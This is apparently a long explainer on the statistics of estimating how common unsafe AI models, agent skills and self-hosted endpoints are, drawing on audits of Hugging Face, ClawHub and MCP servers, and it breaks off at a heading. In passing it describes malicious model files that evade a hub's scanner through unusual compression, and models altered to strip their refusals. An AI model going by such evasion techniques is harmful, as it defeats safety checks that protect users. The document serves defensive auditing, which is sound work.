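# Estimating how common unsafe deployments are across large, shifting AI model ecosystems

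## What is being counted, and why a raw count is not a prevalence

The prevalence of unsafe AI deployments is the share of publicly available AI models and tools that break a safety rule set in advance. Auditors must estimate it from samples because the collections hold millions of items and keep changing during testing. The methods come mostly from survey statistics, epidemiology and ecology, where researchers have long had to count populations they could not see in full.

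The largest collections are model hubs, websites where anyone can publish the files of a trained model for others to download. Hugging Face, the biggest, grew from 2.43 million public model repositories to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's own figures. Custom-chatbot stores, such as OpenAI's GPT Store, offer chatbots that users have built by adding instructions and documents to a company's model. Agent-skill registries, such as ClawHub for the OpenClaw agent, distribute packages of instructions and code that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) can load for a particular job. Tool-server registries list servers through which a model can reach databases, files and other services. Self-hosted endpoints, which have no storefront, are models that people run on their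 own machines and leave reachable at an internet address.

A listing is an entry in a hub, store or registry. A deployment is a model or tool that people can use now, whether through a listing or directly at a network address. The two overlap only partly, because one listing may hold files that nobody has run for years and another may supply the weights for thousands of private installations.

### Rule, unit and date

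Prevalence is the number of unsafe items divided by the total number of items. To compute it, an auditor needs a written rule for what counts as "unsafe", the same unit for both counts, and a date. Most published figures on AI marketplaces lack at least one of these.

The best-known figure comes from a malware scan of Hugging Face. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (May 2026) reported that Protect AI, a security company, had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues across 51,700 of them. The same article said Hugging Face hosts more than a million models, which is hard to reconcile with a scan of four million.

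According to Protect AI's announcement *4M Models Scanned*, the company had scanned 4.47 million model *versions* in 1.41 million *repositories* by 1 April 2025. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, explains that a model on Hugging Face is essentially a Git repository, which is a folder of files with a history of its changes. Each commit, or saved change, triggers a scan, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* documentation. A repository that is edited often can therefore appear many times in a count of versions, and the average here was a little more than three versions per repository.

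Protect AI wrote that the 352,000 issues were in 51,700 "models" but did not specify whether it meant versions or repositories. If it meant versions, the scanner flagged 1.2% of them; if it meant repositories, it flagged 3.7%. Either way, at most 3.7% of scanned repositories had a flag, because 51,700 flagged versions cannot be in more than 51,700 repositories. The number of issues cannot be the numerator of a prevalence estimate, because one model can have many issues, and the flagged models averaged nearly seven each.

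The count also depends on the rule for calling a model unsafe. Some model file formats can run code on the user's computer when the file is loaded, and Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, treats that ability as unsafe "regardless of intent". The company's reason is that attackers can disguise a payload as harmless code. This is a reasonable policy for someone deciding what to load, but it means the 51,700 models include an unknown number whose authors meant no harm. The Next Web reports that JFrog, another security company, found just over 100 models capable of running arbitrary code. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models with a different tool, Protect AI found 3,354, or about 0.8%, that used functions able to do so. The difference between that 0.8% and the later 1.2% or 3.7% does not establish a trend, because Protect AI changed the tool between the two scans and kept adding kinds of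 threat for it to detect.

The Next Web reports that Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills in the ClawHub registry and found that 341 of them, or 11.9%, were malicious. This figure is a prevalence because the audit applied one rule to one kind of unit across a complete list. Another company, Snyk, examined a broader set of agent skills and classified roughly 20% as malicious, while 36% had some kind of security flaw. A writer could therefore cite 12%, 20% or 36% as the share of unsafe agent skills, and each figure would be correct under its own rule and for its own population.

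ClawHub also shows why a definition of prevalence needs a date. Koi traced 335 of the 341 malicious skills to one coordinated operation. If the registry had deleted those 335 the next morning, prevalence would have dropped from 11.9% to 0.2%, but a new attacker could have got in just as easily. Protect AI's total for Hugging Face had been accumulating since October 2024, so it may include models that were already gone by April 2025 and would not count toward prevalence on a day that month. Dividing the old 51,700 by the 2.96 million repositories of August 2026 would not update the figure, because the resulting 1.7% would combine a count and a total from different dates.

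Even with a date and a unit, an auditor must still decide what to include in the denominator. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 public repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. They wanted to know what makes models popular, so they dropped repositories less than 180 days old, those smaller than 300 mebibytes and those with fewer than two likes. That left 66,909, or 2.5% of the hub. The filters suit their question, but an auditor who tested only the remaining repositories and reported a result for "Hugging Face models" would be describing a small and unusually well-liked part of the hub. The auditor must also decide how to count copies. The AI Wire's summary gives 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers, of which Qwen itself published only 54. If a base model breaks the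 rule, an auditor who counts repositories will count many of its conversions as further unsafe items, while one who counts distinct models will count only one unsafe item.

Social media companies faced the problem with raw counts earlier. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) points out that when a platform removes more hate speech than before, the cause may be more hate speech, more moderation or a change of policy. Dividing violations by the total amount of content removes some of this ambiguity. Facebook publishes such a ratio, for instance 2 violating posts in 1,000, and computes it from a sample of the content that people have seen. A post with a million views is therefore much more likely to enter the sample than a post with ten.

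### Listings and use

A sample of what people see estimates a different quantity from a sample of what exists. An invented marketplace of 1,000,000 listings illustrates the difference. The head is the 1,000 most popular listings, the middle is the next 99,000, and the tail is the remaining 900,000.

| Band | Listings | Share of downloads | Share unsafe | Unsafe listings | Share of all downloads that goes to unsafe listings |
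|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1,000 | 80% | 1% | 10 | 0.80% |
| Middle | 99,000 | 15% | 3% | 2,970 | 0.45% |
| Tail | 900,000 | 5% | 5% | 45,000 | 0.25% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 100% | | 47,980 | 1.50% |

Listing prevalence counts every listing once:

(10 + 2,970 + 45,000) / 1,000,000 = 4.8%

Exposure-weighted prevalence counts every listing in proportion to its use, with downloads standing in for use:

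(0.80 × 1%) + (0.15 × 3%) + (0.05 × 5%) = 1.5%

Both figures are correct, although one is three times the other. The order can also reverse if attackers concentrate on popular listings. If 5% of the head and 1% of the tail are unsafe, listing prevalence falls to 1.2% and exposure-weighted prevalence rises to 4.5%. An auditor can't estimate one figure from the other without knowing how safety varies with popularity, which is usually part of what the audit is meant to find out.

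The second calculation assumes that downloads are spread evenly within each band, so that each head listing has 0.08% of the total. In real marketplaces, downloads are very uneven. If one of the ten unsafe head listings had 9% of all downloads, exposure-weighted prevalence would exceed 10%, but listing prevalence would not change.

A marketplace hiring reviewers needs listing prevalence, because 47,980 unsafe listings create roughly the same amount of work whether or not anyone downloads them. A regulator who wants to know whether checks at upload are working needs it too. Someone estimating harm to ordinary users needs the exposure-weighted figure, which also changes which listings to remove first. Removing the ten unsafe listings in the head would eliminate more than half of the exposure, while removing all 45,000 in the tail would eliminate a sixth.

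Neither the listing prevalence nor the exposure-weighted prevalence suits some decisions. A company that installs only well-known models should look at the 1% in the head. Someone seeking a model to help with a crime needs to find only one, so for that risk the existence of unsafe listings matters more than any average. Agents can also choose tools from a registry without a human looking. An agent that matches a skill's description to its task and ignores popularity faces a risk closer to the listing prevalence than to the exposure-weighted one.

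### How concentrated downloads are

The invented marketplace is, if anything, more even than Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) uses the full history of weekly downloads on Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. The 200 most-downloaded models from each of the 265 weeks came to 2,875 different models, about 0.15% of the hub, and accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. The paper also excludes every model with fewer than 200 total downloads, which removes more than a million of the 1.88 million models but only 2.4% of the downloads.

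Downloads are concentrated even among the most popular models. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman examined the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026 and found that the top ten had 24.8% of that group's downloads and the top hundred had 53.4%. One model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 9.1%. It is a small embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for search engines and similar software.

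Published figures on concentration differ, so an auditor should check how the models were counted before using a figure in a sampling plan. Hugging Face (2026) attributed the same 49.6% of downloads to "the top 200 most downloaded models". The matching percentage suggests that the company treated 265 weekly lists as a single list. An auditor relying on that version would expect to cover about half of all downloads by testing 200 models, but the original figure was based on 2,875.

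A larger discrepancy concerns how many models have at least 200 downloads. By The AI Wire's summary, 85.6% of models in August 2026 had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. That leaves about 426,000 models with 200 or more, half of the 851,000 that Longpre and colleagues had found a year earlier. A model's lifetime total cannot fall, so unless uploaders deleted several hundred thousand of these models, the two analyses must have counted downloads by different rules.

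### Why downloads are a poor proxy for use

Rules for counting downloads differ. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) defines a download as any request to the service that hosts the model files, including requests from scripts. Longpre and colleagues had access to internal Hugging Face data that counts at most one download per user, per model, per day. Neither rule measures how often anyone runs a model.

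Download counts can overstate or understate how much a model is used. Automated test systems repeatedly download the same small models. For example, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, downloads OPT-125M for its own software tests, and hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. Conversely, Lambert and Brand note that a company can download a model once and serve it from its own machines indefinitely, which counts as a single download. Cloud providers that store copies have the same effect.

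Other measures of popularity rank models differently. Wu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between downloads and likes in their filtered set, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relation. Only one repository was among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked in 2026. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months but only 5,156 likes.

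Lambert and Brand still defend downloads as a measure, because they find that the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends. That may be enough for comparing regions over several years, but downloads are less reliable for weighting an audit. By their own numbers, Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026, more than twice the combined total of the next eight major developers. Yet in January 2026 the leading developers of open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models and counts the text processed, were DeepSeek with 31.1% and Xiaomi with 27.2%. The result of an audit weighted by downloads would therefore depend mostly on whether Qwen's models are safe, while weighting by OpenRouter traffic would make it depend mostly on DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a measure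 because its selection of models and its user base are limited.

The practical answer is to state which weight is used and to try more than one. Longpre and colleagues do something similar by counting only downloads within a year of a model's creation, on the theory that later ones come largely from outdated automatic software. In the invented marketplace, if half of the head's downloads are automatic and the auditor discards them, exposure-weighted prevalence rises from 1.5% to 1.8%. The auditor can report this shift and note that one of its size would rarely change a decision.

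### Errors of sampling and errors of testing

Suppose the auditor of the invented marketplace draws 1,000 listings at random and tests each one perfectly. About 48 should turn out unsafe, but one sample might contain 40 and the next 57. This luck of the draw is sampling error. A confidence interval expresses its size: a 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated samples, would capture the true value 95% of the time. For an observed share *p* in a sample of *n*, a common approximation is

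*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 48 unsafe listings in a sample of 1,000, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 6.1%. Its width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it requires four times as many listings. The formula does not include the size of the marketplace, so as long as the sample is a small part of the whole, 1,000 random draws are about as informative for three million listings as for one million.

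Bias is error in a consistent direction, and a larger sample does not reduce it. If the auditor samples only from the marketplace's "most popular" page, the estimate will settle near 1%, and testing more of that page will make the wrong answer look more precise. A list that leaves out part of the population can also bias the estimate. Koi Security's audit of ClawHub had no sampling error, since it covered every skill, but its result could still be wrong if its test misclassified some skills.

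A test's sensitivity is the share of unsafe items it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe items it leaves unflagged. Attackers try to lower sensitivity. The Next Web describes malicious models on Hugging Face whose makers compressed the files in an unusual format, which broke the hub's own scanner. Because safe items are much more common than unsafe ones, even a small shortfall in specificity can produce many false alarms. If the auditor runs a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on the whole invented marketplace, it flags 43,182 of the 47,980 unsafe listings, along with 47,601 safe ones. The share flagged is 9.1%, nearly double the true 4.8%, and more than half of the flags are false alarms.

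In content moderation, Wei and colleagues call sensitivity "recall" and use "precision" for the share of flagged items that really are violations, which is 48% in this example. They warn against using accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, whenever violations are rare. A test that approved every listing in the marketplace would be 95.2% accurate but would find no violations.

Finding no unsafe items in a sample does not mean there are none in the population. The usual formula for a confidence interval is unsuitable here because it gives a width of zero when the observed share is zero. The rule of three gives an approximate upper limit instead. If a share *p* of a large population is unsafe, the chance that *n* random draws are all safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 −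 *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is close to 3/*n*.

An auditor who tests 300 random listings and finds none unsafe can put the upper limit on prevalence at about 1%. With only 30 clean results, the limit is about 10%, and supporting a claim of less than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000. These limits apply to listing prevalence if the auditor draws uniformly from the catalogue, but to bound exposure-weighted prevalence, the auditor has to draw in proportion to use. They also assume that the test catches every unsafe item. If it catches only half, 300 clean results are compatible with a prevalence of 2%.

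## Building a list to sample from

A random sample has to come from a list, which survey statisticians call the sampling frame. An ideal frame contains every member of the population once and nothing else. The auditor then knows each item's chance of selection, called its inclusion probability, and can work out a margin of error. An item missing from the frame has no chance of selection, however large the sample. Real frames also contain dead entries, entries that don't belong and several copies of the same item.

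Researchers who study AI models and tools have built their lists in four main ways. They have downloaded a registry's whole catalogue, searched it for keywords, scanned the internet for running services, or taken the most popular items.

### Downloading the whole catalogue

Hugging Face has a public interface that returns its catalogue page by page. Wu and colleagues requested 1,000 repositories at a time and followed the link in each response to the next page, which took about 2,670 requests. After deleting nine duplicates, they had 2,669,500 repositories. If an auditor drew 1,000 of these at random, each would have about a 1 in 2,670 chance of being selected, so each sampled repository would represent about 2,670 in the catalogue.

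The catalogue leaves out private repositories and models hosted on other sites. This does not affect an audit of Hugging Face's public repositories, but omitting models hosted elsewhere leaves a serious gap in an audit of all downloadable models.

Researchers often discard much of a complete list before they use it. Wu and colleagues applied their filters in this order:

| Filter | Repositories left | Share removed at this step |
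|---|---|---|
| None | 2,669,500 | |
| Created before 1 September 2025 | 1,935,844 | 27% |
| At least 300 mebibytes | 967,002 | 50% |
| At least two likes | 66,909 | 93% |

In a safety audit, each filter would exclude a different source of risk. The age filter excludes the newest uploads, which can differ sharply from older ones. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, counts models that someone has deliberately modified to remove their trained refusal of harmful requests. Producers published about 89 original models of this kind a month in the 22 months before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. An audit that used the age filter would have missed that entire increase. The size filter removes many small add-on files that modify a larger model without containing it. The likes filter removes nearly all obscure uploads, which moderators are least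 likely to have checked.

Many registries offer no complete catalogue. *GPTs Window Shopping* (2024) reports that OpenAI's custom chatbots had no single index and that the keyword search displayed only 12 more chatbots with each interaction. The researchers therefore crawled the web for several days and found 349,000. A crawler is more likely to reach a chatbot that many pages link to, so chatbots have unequal and unknown chances of being included in the list.

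*OpenSkillRisk* (2026) reduced this problem for agent skills by combining the site index of one marketplace, Skills.rest, with crawling in random order, so that the collection would not lean towards popular skills or those early in the alphabet. Random order helps when a crawl stops early, but it does not help with pages that the crawler cannot reach, and it does not by itself give the auditor inclusion probabilities.

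### Searching for keywords

Keyword search is attractive when unsafe items are rare, because a random sample of 1,000 repositories might contain only a handful. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 43 terms that strongly suggest an uncensored model and 12 that do so only in context, including Chinese and Japanese terms. It also collected everything published by 15 prolific producers. GPT-5 then sorted the resulting 17,727 candidates and rejected 30.3% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 repositories consisted of 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges of several models and 178 datasets.

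An earlier study reached a similar number using a different method. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched Hugging Face for 15 terms and for the names of 41 mainstream models, and added models from a directory and from suspicious applications. By July 2025 they had 17,104 candidate "uncensorship-related" models. A classifier that traced how models and datasets derive from one another labelled 11,598 of them uncensored.

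The counts of 11,598 and 12,360 measure different things. Lin and colleagues counted any model without adequate safeguards, including Mistral-7B-v0.1, a widely used base model that never had any. 10a Labs counted only deliberate removals of safeguards, and only in repositories published since January 2024.

Neither count has a sampling error, because each team classified everything its search returned rather than drawing a random sample. The uncertainty is in coverage, the share of all uncensored models that the search could find. A keyword search misses models with uninformative names and empty descriptions, and checking the matches can't show how many such models exist. Lin and colleagues tested 84 of the models they had labelled uncensored and confirmed every one, which is good evidence only about the models their search found.

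Keyword matching correctly classified 74% of 2,436 models whose status was already known. That figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the uncensored models in the test either came from a directory of uncensored models or carried an "Uncensored" tag. The test left out models that nobody had labelled.

Dividing a keyword count by the size of the hub does not give the prevalence, because the search can miss models. Lin and colleagues report discovering 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, or about 1.7%. But their classifier examined only 17,104 candidates, and the remaining models might include any number of uncensored ones. Dividing by 17,104 gives 68%, but this doesn't describe the whole hub either, since the candidates were selected largely because they looked uncensored.

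A keyword count can supply a rough minimum for prevalence, but not a maximum. 10a Labs finished collecting in early March 2026, within days of Wu and colleagues' crawl. Its 12,182 models, not counting datasets, are 0.46% of the 2,669,500 repositories in that crawl. If the audit's rule treats all 12,182 models as unsafe, listing prevalence on the hub was at least about half a percent, minus any models GPT-5 misclassified. How many it misclassified is unknown, because 10a Labs did not check its labels against human judgement.

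Tags chosen by uploaders have the same weakness as keywords. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models. Nearly all were meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people, and 80% were small add-on files, which a 300-mebibyte filter tends to remove. The count includes only models whose creators used the tag. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some creators hide a model's purpose to stay within a site's rules, so a search may work worst for the models an auditor most wants to find.

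The same study also reports true proportions. The researchers collected 15,349 models whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux, two families of image generators, and labelled every one by hand. Deepfake models made up 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion group and 29% of the Flux group. These percentages cover a narrow population, which excludes models with other names and models with fewer than 10 downloads a month on Hugging Face or 250 in total on Civitai.

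In this second collection, which ran to the end of 2024, Hawkins and colleagues found just under 200 deepfake models on Hugging Face. Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai later banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July 2025 that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. An auditor whose list covered only Civitai would have recorded a large improvement while thousands of the banned models were still available on Hugging Face.

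Search results need cleaning before an auditor can sample from them. For *Inside the Skill Market*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched four agent-skill marketplaces with 110 software-engineering keywords and collected 775,790 results. Removing duplicates within each marketplace left 29,416 skills, each of which had appeared 26 times on average. Removing duplicates across marketplaces left 25,139, and two relevance filters cut that to 13,564. Of those, 2,067 (15%) linked to repositories that no longer existed. An auditor who kept these dead entries in the denominator would understate how common unsafe skills are among those people can still install.

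Only 6.3% of the final 11,497 skills appeared in more than one marketplace. Searching all four therefore found far more skills than searching any one of them, but the small overlap suggests that the searches still missed many. Capture-recapture methods can use such overlaps to estimate how many were missed.

Keywords are most useful alongside a complete catalogue. The auditor can test a sample of the models that match and a separate random sample of the rest, then combine the results, weighting each by the number of models in its group. This gives uncensored models whose names don't match any keyword a known chance of selection.

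### Scanning the network

Self-hosted models have no catalogue, so researchers search the internet for traces of the software that runs them. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*. For each of 15 programs, they searched for its usual port (the numbered channel on which it accepts connections), page title or response header. They found 320,102 services in April 2025, almost half of them running Ollama, a program for serving language models.

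This kind of search misses services whose operators have moved them to another port or changed their titles, and any program outside the chosen 15. It also finds services that may not involve a language model. The list includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks and 4,526 services built with FastAPI, together 9% of the total, and both tools are used for general programming. An operator who runs Ollama with Open WebUI, a common chat interface for it, may also be counted twice.

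Hou and colleagues drew random samples within each category for closer testing, aiming for a margin of error of five percentage points. Their results generalise to the services that FOFA had indexed under those descriptions. They would generalise to all self-hosted models only if operators who change the default settings are no more careful than those who don't, which seems unlikely.

Two counts of servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to call outside tools, differ by a factor of more than 30. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) took candidate addresses from eleven sources, including package registries, tool directories and three internet-wide search engines. Padilla contacted each address and kept those that completed the protocol's opening exchange. Four rounds in July 2026 confirmed 640 different servers. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*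 had reported more than 21,000 in May.

Padilla calls the 640 a lower bound and attributes the gap to servers with unusual ports and security certificates. The search method probably also contributed. Several sources, including the Censys and FOFA queries, relied on MCP-related text in hostnames or certificates, and the program stopped at 500 results per Censys query. Censys, which scans the internet itself, found that 61.5% of the services answered at an IP address with no hostname. Padilla's queries would often have missed servers without a revealing name.

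The larger figure is also incomplete. Censys began looking for MCP services on 24 April 2026, had found 12,520 four days later and passed 21,000 on 6 May. Most of that growth must have come from the scanner finding servers that were already there. Censys counts services, and the 12,520 services ran on only 8,758 addresses, one of which hosted 177. Some may be decoys set up to attract attackers. Censys judged that a group of servers advertising production passwords and keys was most likely fake. An auditor who counts decoys as unsafe deployments will overstate the danger to users.

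### Starting with the most popular items

Selecting the most popular items takes the least work, because the registry has already ranked them. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (2024) used independent directories to select the 10,000 custom chatbots with the most conversations. OpenAI's own store displayed only 112, with 16 in each of seven categories.

A more recent example is *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the research organisation AI Forensics. It studied whether Hugging Face's Spaces, small web applications that let visitors run a model in the browser, could produce sexual images of real people without their consent. On 25 June 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks. They used a language model to read the source code of those that produced images or video, and found a check on the output in 3% of them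 and no check on the user's input in any.

The researchers then took the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked most relevant and prompted each to undress a person in an AI-generated picture. They used one plain request and did not try to jailbreak the models. Seven of the top nine produced the undressed image.

This shows that some of the most prominent tools on the site had the capability, which can be established without a random sample. It also supports a complaint about moderation, because the platform's ranking had put these tools in front of visitors. It does not show that 78% of image-editing models would comply, or that 97% of the site's 1.5 million Spaces lack output checks. The most-liked Spaces number at most 1,400, less than 0.1% of the total, and are not a random sample. Obscure Spaces could be worse because fewer people report them, or better because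 many perform harmless tasks. Even if the nine models had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around seven out of nine would run from about 40% to 97%.

Bouchaud and Semenzin also ran their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and always returned an error. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. They regard this as a minimum for such tools, because they had not advertised theirs as suitable for sexual content. But the figure could also be too high, because users who get an error may reword the request and try again, and removing duplicates eliminates only identical submissions. The 73% is a share of requests to a few Spaces, so an auditor cannot use it as the share of Spaces that are unsafe.

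A random sample of Spaces is feasible, though incomplete. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, report that 83% of the 55 "trending" image-editing Spaces use Gradio, a toolkit that lets a program submit requests. The others would need testing by hand, and an auditor who skipped them would leave some Spaces untested even with a perfect list.

### Copies and the choice of unit

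10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models, which had 8,164 repackaged copies, an average of 2.4 each. Most repackaging compresses a model so that it can run on ordinary computers. The copies are unevenly spread. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies by other people, and three accounts made 52% of all the copies.

An auditor can count models, repositories or publishers. Counts by model and by repository give different prevalences when people copy unsafe models more often than safe ones. Suppose a hub has 100,000 distinct models, of which 2,000 are unsafe, and each unsafe model has 2.4 copies on average while each safe one has 0.5. Including the originals, the hub holds 6,800 unsafe repositories and 147,000 safe ones. Prevalence is 2% by model and 4.4% by repository.

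Counting repositories suits a moderation team, which must deal with each copy separately. Counting models suits a researcher asking how often developers produce something unsafe, and counting publishers suits a platform considering account bans. The uncensored models come from at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom published only one such model, so banning the largest producers would leave most of the others in place.

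If the unit is the model but the frame lists repositories, a model with four repositories has four chances of being selected. The auditor can correct for this by weighting each sampled repository by one divided by the number of repositories that hold the same model. In the invented hub, unsafe models occupy an average of 3.4 repositories each (the original plus 2.4 copies), and safe models occupy an average of 1.5. Dividing 6,800 by 3.4 and 147,000 by 1.5 recovers the 2,000 unsafe and 98,000 safe models. Testing only one copy of a model assumes that all its copies behave alike, but compression can change a model's answers.

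The correction depends on recognising copies, which can be done in several ways. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, compared 137,470 skills. Looking only for identical files, they found 20,016 redundant entries, leaving about 117,000 distinct skills. With their own detector, which compares descriptions, instructions and code separately, they found 81,427, leaving 56,043. *Agent Skills* (2026) compared names instead and found that 46.3% of listings shared a name with another listing, although skills with the same name may have different content.

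Exact matching is the easiest method to repeat, but an attacker can defeat it by changing one line in each copy. Looser matching catches edited copies but sometimes merges skills that differ in the one line that matters for safety. Zhu and colleagues found that 95% of their matched pairs had different authors, so an auditor cannot find most copies by grouping skills by publisher.

### How far off an incomplete list can be

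An auditor who knows what share of the population the list covers can put a limit on the damage. Let *c* be the covered share, *p* the prevalence among covered items and *q* the unknown prevalence among the rest. The true prevalence is

*cp* + (1 − *c*)*q*

The uncovered items could all be safe (*q* = 0) or all unsafe (*q* = 1), so the true unsafe rate lies between *cp* and *cp* + (1 − *c*). This range is 1 − *c* wide, and testing more of the covered items does not narrow it.

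In Padilla's audit, 414 of the 640 confirmed servers went through full testing, and 380 of those, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth, a standard login system. The other 226 had refused the test program's requests, answered in an unusable form or gone offline. Servers that reject requests from unknown clients are more likely to have a login system, so 91.8% is probably too high for the whole group. Padilla writes that the study cannot bound this bias, but the formula can do so for the 640 servers. With *c* = 414/640 = 64.7% and *p* = 91.8%, the share without OAuth is between 59.4% and 94.7%. Most of the confirmed servers therefore lacked OAuth, even if all 226 untested ones had it.

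If the 414 servers are treated as part of the 21,000 in the Censys data, *c* is 2.0%, and the share of the 21,000 without OAuth could be anything from 1.8% to 99.8%. A random sample of 414 from the Censys list would have taken about the same amount of testing and had a margin of error of at most five percentage points, if nearly all of the sampled servers could be tested. If a third of them had refused, as in Padilla's audit, there would again have been a gap of about 35 points.

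For exposure-weighted prevalence, *c* is the covered share of use, so a list can work well for estimating exposure-weighted prevalence but poorly for listing prevalence. Longpre and colleagues' rule of excluding models with fewer than 200 downloads keeps about 45% of Hugging Face's models but 97.6% of its downloads. An auditor who tested only the remaining models could place exposure-weighted prevalence within a range of 2.4 points, but listing prevalence only within a range of 55 points. If 3% of the covered models were unsafe, the share of all models that are unsafe could be anywhere from 1.4% to 56%.

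Few auditors would believe the upper end of that range, and they can narrow it by assuming a limit on *q*. If the excluded models are at most five times as likely to be unsafe as the covered ones, *q* is at most 15% and the upper limit falls from 56% to 9.6%. The factor of five is a judgement, and a factor of ten would give an upper limit of 18%. Auditors could instead estimate *q* by testing a few hundred randomly chosen excluded models.

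## Dividing the sample between popular and obscure models

An auditor with a usable list still has to decide how to divide the tests between popular and obscure listings. The invented marketplace has 1,000 listings in its head, 99,000 in its middle and 900,000 in its tail. Suppose the auditor can run 3,000 tests and gives each band 1,000. If the tests make no errors, the auditor would expect to find 10 unsafe listings in the head, 30 in the middle and 50 in the tail, for a total of 90 out of 3,000, or 3.0%.

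The pooled estimate of 3.0% matches neither the marketplace's listing prevalence of 4.8% nor its exposure-weighted prevalence of 1.5%. It would be right only if the three bands were equally large or equally used.

### Weighting by inclusion probability

The test results are still good, because the auditor knows every listing's inclusion probability. It was 1 in the head, where the auditor tested everything, 1/99 in the middle and 1/900 in the tail. The inverse of that probability is the listing's weight, the number of listings it stands for. Weighting the unsafe finds gives

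(10 × 1) + (30 × 99) + (50 × 900) = 47,980

unsafe listings out of 1,000,000, which is the true 4.8%.

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general formula in 1952. If *y*ᵢ is 1 for an unsafe listing and 0 for a safe one, and πᵢ is the listing's inclusion probability, the estimated number of unsafe listings is the sum of *y*ᵢ/πᵢ over the sample. A tail listing has a 1 in 900 chance of selection and a weight of 900 when selected, so its average contribution over all possible samples is *y*ᵢ. This does not hold for listings with no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for their absence.

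The auditor can also use the same sample to estimate exposure-weighted prevalence. To do this, the auditor multiplies each *y*ᵢ by the listing's downloads before weighting, then divides the weighted sum by the total downloads of all listings. If listings within each band have equal downloads, this is the same as weighting the three rates by the bands' shares of downloads, which gives the true 1.5%.

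### Neyman allocation

Weighting removes the bias of the equal split, but the split also affects precision. A stratum is a group of listings that the auditor samples separately, such as a popularity band. The stratified estimate of prevalence is the sum of *W*ₕ*p*ₕ, where *p*ₕ is the unsafe share found in stratum *h* and *W*ₕ is the stratum's share of all listings. Its variance, the square of its standard error, is the sum over strata of

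*W*ₕ² × *S*ₕ² / *n*ₕ × (1 − *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ)

Here *N*ₕ is the number of listings in the stratum, *n*ₕ is the number tested, and *S*ₕ is the standard deviation, which for a yes-or-no outcome is √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)). The last factor is zero when the auditor tests the whole stratum, because no sampling error remains.

Ignoring that last factor, one more test in a stratum lowers the variance by about *W*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ². The best plan makes this reduction equal in every stratum, because otherwise the auditor could move a test to where it helps more, so *n*ₕ should be proportional to *N*ₕ*S*ₕ. Alexander Tschuprow found this rule in 1923 and Jerzy Neyman found it in 1934, but it is now usually named after Neyman alone.

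| Band | Listings (*N*) | Standard deviation (*S*) | *N* × *S* | Share of 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1,000 | 0.099 | 99 | 1 |
| Middle | 99,000 | 0.171 | 16,888 | 238 |
| Tail | 900,000 | 0.218 | 196,150 | 2,761 |

This plan estimates listing prevalence with a 95% margin of ±0.76 percentage points, compared with ±1.22 for equal thirds. Survey statisticians express such a loss of precision as a design effect, the variance under the actual design divided by the variance of a simple random sample of the same size. For equal thirds it is about 2.5, so the 3,000 tests are only as precise as a simple random sample of just under 1,200. Kalton, Brick and Lê give a milder example in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*. A country has 80% of its people in one region and 20% in another, and a survey conducts 1,000 interviews in each. If the regions are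 otherwise alike, the design effect is 1.36, and the 2,000 interviews are as precise as a simple random sample of 1,471.

For listing prevalence, Neyman allocation is barely more precise than drawing 3,000 listings at random from the whole catalogue, which also gives a margin of ±0.76. The tail holds 90% of the listings, and its standard deviation is similar to the middle's, so Neyman allocation gains little. A margin of ±0.5 would take about 7,000 tests under either plan.

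### Minimums and maximums

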